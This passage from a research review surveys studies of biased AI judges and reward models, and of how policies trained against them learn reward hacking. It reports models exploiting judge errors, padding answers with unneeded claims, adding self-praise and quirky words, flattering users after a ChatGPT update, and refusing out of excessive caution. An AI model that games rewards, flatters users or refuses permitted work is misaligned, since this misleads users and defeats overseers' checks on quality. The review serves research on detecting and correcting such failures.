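The design of the pairs may matter even more. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, AI judges including Claude 3.7 Sonnet favored sycophantic answers much more often than reward models did. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, adding sycophancy to the worse answer reversed only 8.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts, compared with 10.5 to 20.5% for the reward models. These results can both be true because the tests used different kinds of pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared answers with nearly the same content, so even a slight preference could decide the verdict. In the other test, the preference had to outweigh a real difference in quality.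 Pairs with nearly the same content are better for detecting a bias, while pairs that differ in quality give a better idea of how often it leads to a wrong choice.

### Training judges on biased wrong answers

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* also used biased answers to train both types of scorer. GPT-4o wrote additional answers with subtle errors and a prominent surface feature, such as a confident tone. It then checked whether the preferred answer was still better in each new example, and the 11.9% that failed this check were removed.

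They trained the generative judge in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning on about 100 examples per bias taught it to reason in the style of GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning then gave it a reward of 1 for each correct verdict and deducted 0.5 if the output had the wrong format. For the classifier reward model, they used a contrastive loss,

−log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ)) ],

where s⁺ is the score of the preferred answer, the sum runs over the original rejected answer and the new biased ones, and τ is a constant. The loss is low only if the preferred answer scores well above all the others. The table shows the results for models based on Qwen2.5-7B.

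| Scorer and training | Reversal rate | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, altered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, untrained | 26.9% | 71.8% | 61.4% |
| Judge, fine-tuning only | 26.4% | 72.8% | 60.8% |
| Judge, both stages, no biased answers | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% |
| Judge, both stages, biased answers | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
| Reward model, pairwise loss, no biased answers | 33.3% | 77.0% | 56.9% |
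| Reward model, pairwise loss, biased answers | 14.4% | 75.9% | 77.7% |
| Reward model, contrastive loss, biased answers | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% |

Fine-tuning alone barely improved the judge, which needed reinforcement learning to improve substantially. For the reward model, the biased answers contributed far more to the improvement than the new loss did. Both types ended up with similar reversal rates, so a classifier can learn to resist these features without writing out any reasoning. Learning to reason helped the judge modestly, and how much depended on the teacher. The reversal rate was 14.3% when the first stage taught only verdicts, 14.1% with reasoning from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 10.8% with reasoning from GPT-4o.

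The last column suggests that the scorers trained on biased answers overcorrected. They were 2 to 5 points more accurate on the altered pairs than on the original ones, so they may have learned to treat an assertive tone or a citation as a sign of error. Overcorrection is a risk whenever the added feature appears mainly in rejected answers.

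## Training a model against a biased judge

A bias that barely affects a ranking can dominate the behavior of a policy trained on the same scores. Suppose an otherwise accurate scorer adds 0.5 points to any answer that ends with a summary. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a chatbot that always adds a summary would beat an equally good one that never does in 62% of comparisons, since σ(0.5) = 0.62. This error is limited, and a regression such as style control can reduce it afterwards.

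In training, the same half point can put the feature in almost every output. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds of the feature at the optimum by e^(0.5/0.1) = e^5, or about 148, if the feature is unrelated to everything else the scorer rewards. If 10% of the starting model's answers end with a summary, the odds rise from 1:9 to about 16.5:1, so 94% of the trained policy's answers end with one.

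| β | Increase in odds | Answers with the feature (10% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 times | 15% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 times | 23% |
| 0.2 | 12 times | 58% |
| 0.1 | 148 times | 94% |

Training amplifies real quality in the same way, so a biased scorer can still improve a policy. Real training also usually stops well short of the optimum. But training can reinforce only what the policy sometimes writes, and a small model may never write a correct proof of a hard theorem, though it can add a summary to any answer.

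### Judges that credit unmet criteria

Rubrics should leave less room for such biases, because the judge checks specific criteria instead of giving an overall impression. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. An AI judge decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weight of those criteria divided by the rubric's total weight. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and others used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model.

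Three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as a reference panel but took no part in training. On the starting model's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%. During training, the researchers looked at criteria that the judge had just begun to count as met and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits.

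With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. By the end, most of the policy's apparent gains were errors by the judge. Some of the initial 39% is probably noise, because a judge that scores a criterion inconsistently will sometimes appear to credit it for the first time, but such noise would not explain the rise. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

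Training with the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, still helped at first. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics by physicians, the policy improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising, so someone watching only those scores would have had no reason to stop training. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.316. The exploitation rate under GPT-4o-mini also rose by about 25 percentage points for larger policies, with 14 or 32 billion parameters.

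The judges made three kinds of mistakes, about equally often. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it only implied the required content, or when it was on topic but did not make the required claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of the three kinds was nearly the same for both.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to decide when to stop training without an outside panel. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and compare how probable it finds those answers with and without the rubric in view:

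gap = average of [ log p(answer given prompt) − log p(answer given prompt and rubric) ], per token.

A gap near zero means that the policy already writes much as it would if it were given the rubric. Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The measure needs only the policy's own probabilities, so it is much cheaper than scoring every checkpoint with three frontier models.

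### Rubrics that mostly reward presence

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers if the rubric leaves out something important. To test for this, the researchers compared the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B on medical questions with its starting model. When a panel of three models judged the answers by the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the starting model on 78.4%. The table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

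| Quality | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was on presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, and only 8.6% was on absence criteria, which require it to have no errors or other faults. After training, the share of presence criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

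Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, nine that each require a particular fact and one that forbids false statements. A short answer with four of the facts and no false statements scores 0.5. A long answer with seven of the facts and three false statements scores 0.7. The second and third false statements do not lower the score, because the first already fails the only criterion for accuracy. A policy that cannot predict which facts the rubric requires can therefore raise its score by listing everything plausible.

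The policy's errors fit this account. For a given prompt, checkpoints that met more presence criteria made more claims (correlation 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were false hardly changed (−0.01). The answers seem to contain more errors mainly because they contain more claims. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not retrain the policy on rubrics with a different balance. On HealthBench, where presence criteria have 76.1% of the weight, the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the type of prompt the training rubrics were written for. The smaller drop is consistent with the balance mattering, but the prompts also differed.

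However, the researchers also gave criteria to the judges without a rubric. They named the five qualities in the table and told the judges to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter accurate answer. These instructions closely describe the trained model's weaknesses, so some of the disagreement may come from the difference between the two sets of instructions. No human readers compared the answers, and the researchers trained only one policy per setting. The finding that the rubric rewards longer answers with more false claims is better supported than the figure of 78.4%.

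Possible remedies include giving more weight to absence criteria and revising the rubric as the policy changes. Neither is simple, because it is easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead.

### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training nobody observes true quality, and a judge has many biases at once, so it is hard to tell when a policy starts to exploit one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a bias of their own. Their testbed, CHERRL, calculates

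reward = rubric score + α × b,

where b is 1 if a second judge detects the planted feature and 0 if it does not. The testbed records the two parts separately, which shows when the total keeps rising while the rubric score stalls or falls. The researchers set α to 0.5. That is a large bonus, since they count a rubric score above 0.5 as success.

Researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench. In each run, they biased the judge to give a bonus for one of four features: certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise, or a fixed output format. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. In the other two, the feature may have been too rare in the model's answers for training to reinforce it.

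| Dataset | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medical | blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical | self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. On each dataset, the policy began exploiting features with higher ratios sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the rubric score reinforces such a feature along with the good answers it appears in, until the bonus becomes the main source of reinforcement. Six runs are too few to establish this pattern, but if it holds, policies should be quick to exploit length and formatting, which often accompany good answers.

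Policies that exploited a planted bias scored lower on independent tests than policies trained without one. On IFBench, which tests instruction following, the starting model scored 31.7 and the policy trained without a planted bias scored 33.3, while the three that exploited one scored between 23.7 and 27.3. On HealthBench, a medical test, training without the bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. Two of the three exploiting policies still ended slightly above the starting model, at 43.2 and 44.4, but the third, which had learned to praise itself, fell to 36.1.

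A benchmark scored by an AI judge could fail to detect the damage. On Arena-Hard, the policy that learned self-praise from the instruction data scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 for the starting model and 8.5 for the policy trained without a planted bias. The benchmark's judge may share some of the preferences that training exploited.

The researchers also built an agent that searches training logs for the start of exploitation. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, and narrows down when the change began. Its estimates for the six runs were off by 120 steps in total, compared with 198 for the best general coding agent. All six logs contained exploitation, so this comparison does not measure how often the agent raises false alarms.

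### Goblins and flattery in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case from a commercial product. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in odd metaphors. The cause became clearer with GPT-5.4. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose for ChatGPT, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

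OpenAI had trained the Nerdy personality with a reward for playful, nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets its researchers checked, this reward tended to be higher for outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins than for other outputs for the same task. OpenAI applied the reward only when training with the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of these creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt.

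OpenAI attributes the spread to a feedback loop. The reward favored playful answers, some of which mentioned creatures, so the policy mentioned creatures more often. Some of its answers then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given responses, and this strengthened the habit. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

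OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never offered that personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them to its coding tool, Codex. Removing a biased reward does not remove earlier models' answers from the training data. The evidence for this route is good but circumstantial, since OpenAI describes no experiment that trained the same model with and without the recycled answers.

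A similar but more serious failure had occurred a year earlier. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their ideas indiscriminately, and withdrew it within days. The next month, OpenAI tentatively explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Automatic tests and a trial with some users had looked good, although a few expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. Flattery is harder to detect from user ratings than mentions of goblins are to count, because the people giving the ratings are the ones being flattered.

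### What a length penalty changed besides length

OpenAI could drop the reward for the Nerdy personality, but a developer whose reward model favors long answers usually wants to keep the reward model and correct the bias. Lamparth and colleagues argue that correcting the bias can push the policy toward another surface feature, an effect they call reward bias substitution.

In their main experiment, they trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO and a recent Skywork reward model, and deducted λ points for every 100 tokens in an answer. They trained four policies at each of three values of λ. They then tested the policies on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and asked for the probability that each answer was correct.

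| Measure | Starting model | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. A developer who checked only answer length and the multiple-choice test MMLU would have considered the penalty a success. The size of the loss is uncertain. At λ = 8, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52. At λ = 4, the changes in accuracy and confidence could be due to chance.

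The researchers argue that a length penalty adds to the policy's incentive to drop hedges, because hedges take up tokens and reward models already penalize them. This is plausible, but stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the increase in calibration error comes from wrong answers rather than bolder claims. The researchers also did not test whether the reward model gave the trained policies' confident answers higher scores. The experiment clearly shows that a length penalty can do hidden harm, but it is weaker evidence that the policy had switched from exploiting length to exploiting confidence.

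Lamparth and colleagues cite a similar result from Miao and colleagues (2025), who trained policies with PPO and a length penalty. The policies' win rate still declined late in training, and they began to refuse requests out of excessive caution. But Miao and colleagues did not measure whether policies trained without the penalty refused less often.

A length penalty could also encourage sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. After controlling for model and prompt, responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty would slightly favor them. In the training experiment, however, the penalty had no clear effect on how often a policy abandoned its answer when a user questioned it.

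### Why a fixed test set cannot certify a correction

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a test cannot always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if it includes the true quality of every response. Their proof uses a simple setting in which each response has a length L, a confidence C and a quality Q. The reward model's score is L + C + Q, and the correction removes L.

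In the starting policy, the three features follow a normal distribution, each with a variance of 1. Training on a weighted sum of the features shifts their averages by the covariance matrix times the weights, divided by β. Removing L from the reward therefore changes the trained policy's averages by

change in C = −cov(L, C)/β and change in Q = −cov(L, Q)/β,

where the covariances are those among the starting policy's own answers. If its longer answers tend to be better, removing the reward for length lowers quality. The table shows four starting policies with β = 1.

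| cov(L, C) | cov(L, Q) | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | overcorrection |

The four cases differ only in the starting policy. They share a reward model, a correction and a test set, so their test scores are identical. Adding more features to the test, or more responses of the same kind, would not help tell them apart.

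In the case of harmful substitution, confidence falls. The definition of substitution covers any change in another spurious feature, including a decrease, so it is broader than a policy moving from one exploit to another. If the sign of cov(L, C) were reversed, confidence would rise, as it did slightly in the experiment.

The theorem shows that a fixed test can fail, not that it usually does. Lamparth and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues, who trained policies on ten reward models. The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation with the quality of the results of 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO. Fixed tests are therefore informative but leave much unexplained. There is also an exception when the test responses come from the starting policy. One can then estimate what the trained policy would write by weighting each response by exp(reward/β), though this is unreliable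 if training favors answers that the starting policy rarely gives.

A second theorem states that developers can identify the outcome by comparing the policies trained before and after the correction. This follows almost directly from the definitions, which refer only to changes in quality and in the listed features. The comparison requires a measure of true quality, which developers lack, and it cannot detect a change in an unlisted feature.

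### Published corrections and the missing evidence

Lamparth and colleagues then re-tested two published corrections for length bias. One is Huang and colleagues' local regression, and the other removes a length direction from the reward model's internal state. Llama-3.2-1B wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and five reward models chose the best answer with and without a correction.

Across the pooled answers to AlpacaEval prompts, the regression reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt, so the table shows the correlation within prompts. It also shows how often the answer chosen with the regression beat the one chosen without it, after controlling for length.

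| Reward model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% |

The two correlations can differ. Suppose a reward model gives a score of 1 to answers of 50 and 100 tokens to one prompt, and a score of 3 to answers of 300 and 350 tokens to another. Length doesn't affect the score within either prompt, but a straight line fitted to all four points rises by about 0.008 per token. Subtracting that line leaves the longer answer to each prompt almost 0.4 points behind the shorter one. The correction removes a difference between prompts and creates a bias toward short answers.

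On school math problems, the regression made the correlation within prompts positive for all five reward models. Average accuracy fell from 62.1% to 61.2%, and AllenAI's model lost 3.6 points. Removing the length direction generally worked better, with win rates above 50% for four of the five models. AllenAI's had a win rate of 46.2%, the lowest in the test, even though its correlation within prompts had moved almost to zero, so eliminating a measured bias evidently doesn't guarantee better choices.

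This comparison has some weaknesses. Lamparth and Fein helped develop the correction that did better, and they did not tune the regression for each reward model. The effects on win rates were mostly small. Length was the only feature they measured, so the two cases in which the regression lowered the win rate could be either overcorrection or substitution.

The researchers also surveyed 30 publications on correcting preference learning for bias. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes only from the re-test. Another twelve measured the trained or selected outputs and reported an improvement, but did not report the effect on a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining thirteen did not measure the quality of a policy's outputs. By Lamparth and colleagues' standard, none of the 30 demonstrated a successful correction.

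That standard is strict, because every other listed feature must stay the same within the margin of error. A correction that improves answers but also makes them slightly more formal would not count as a full success. The survey therefore shows that the evidence is incomplete, not that the corrections failed. The direct evidence that a penalty on one feature harms another comes from one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts. The researchers measured length, confidence and sycophancy, but not formatting, politeness or refusals, so they may have missed other changes in the policies.
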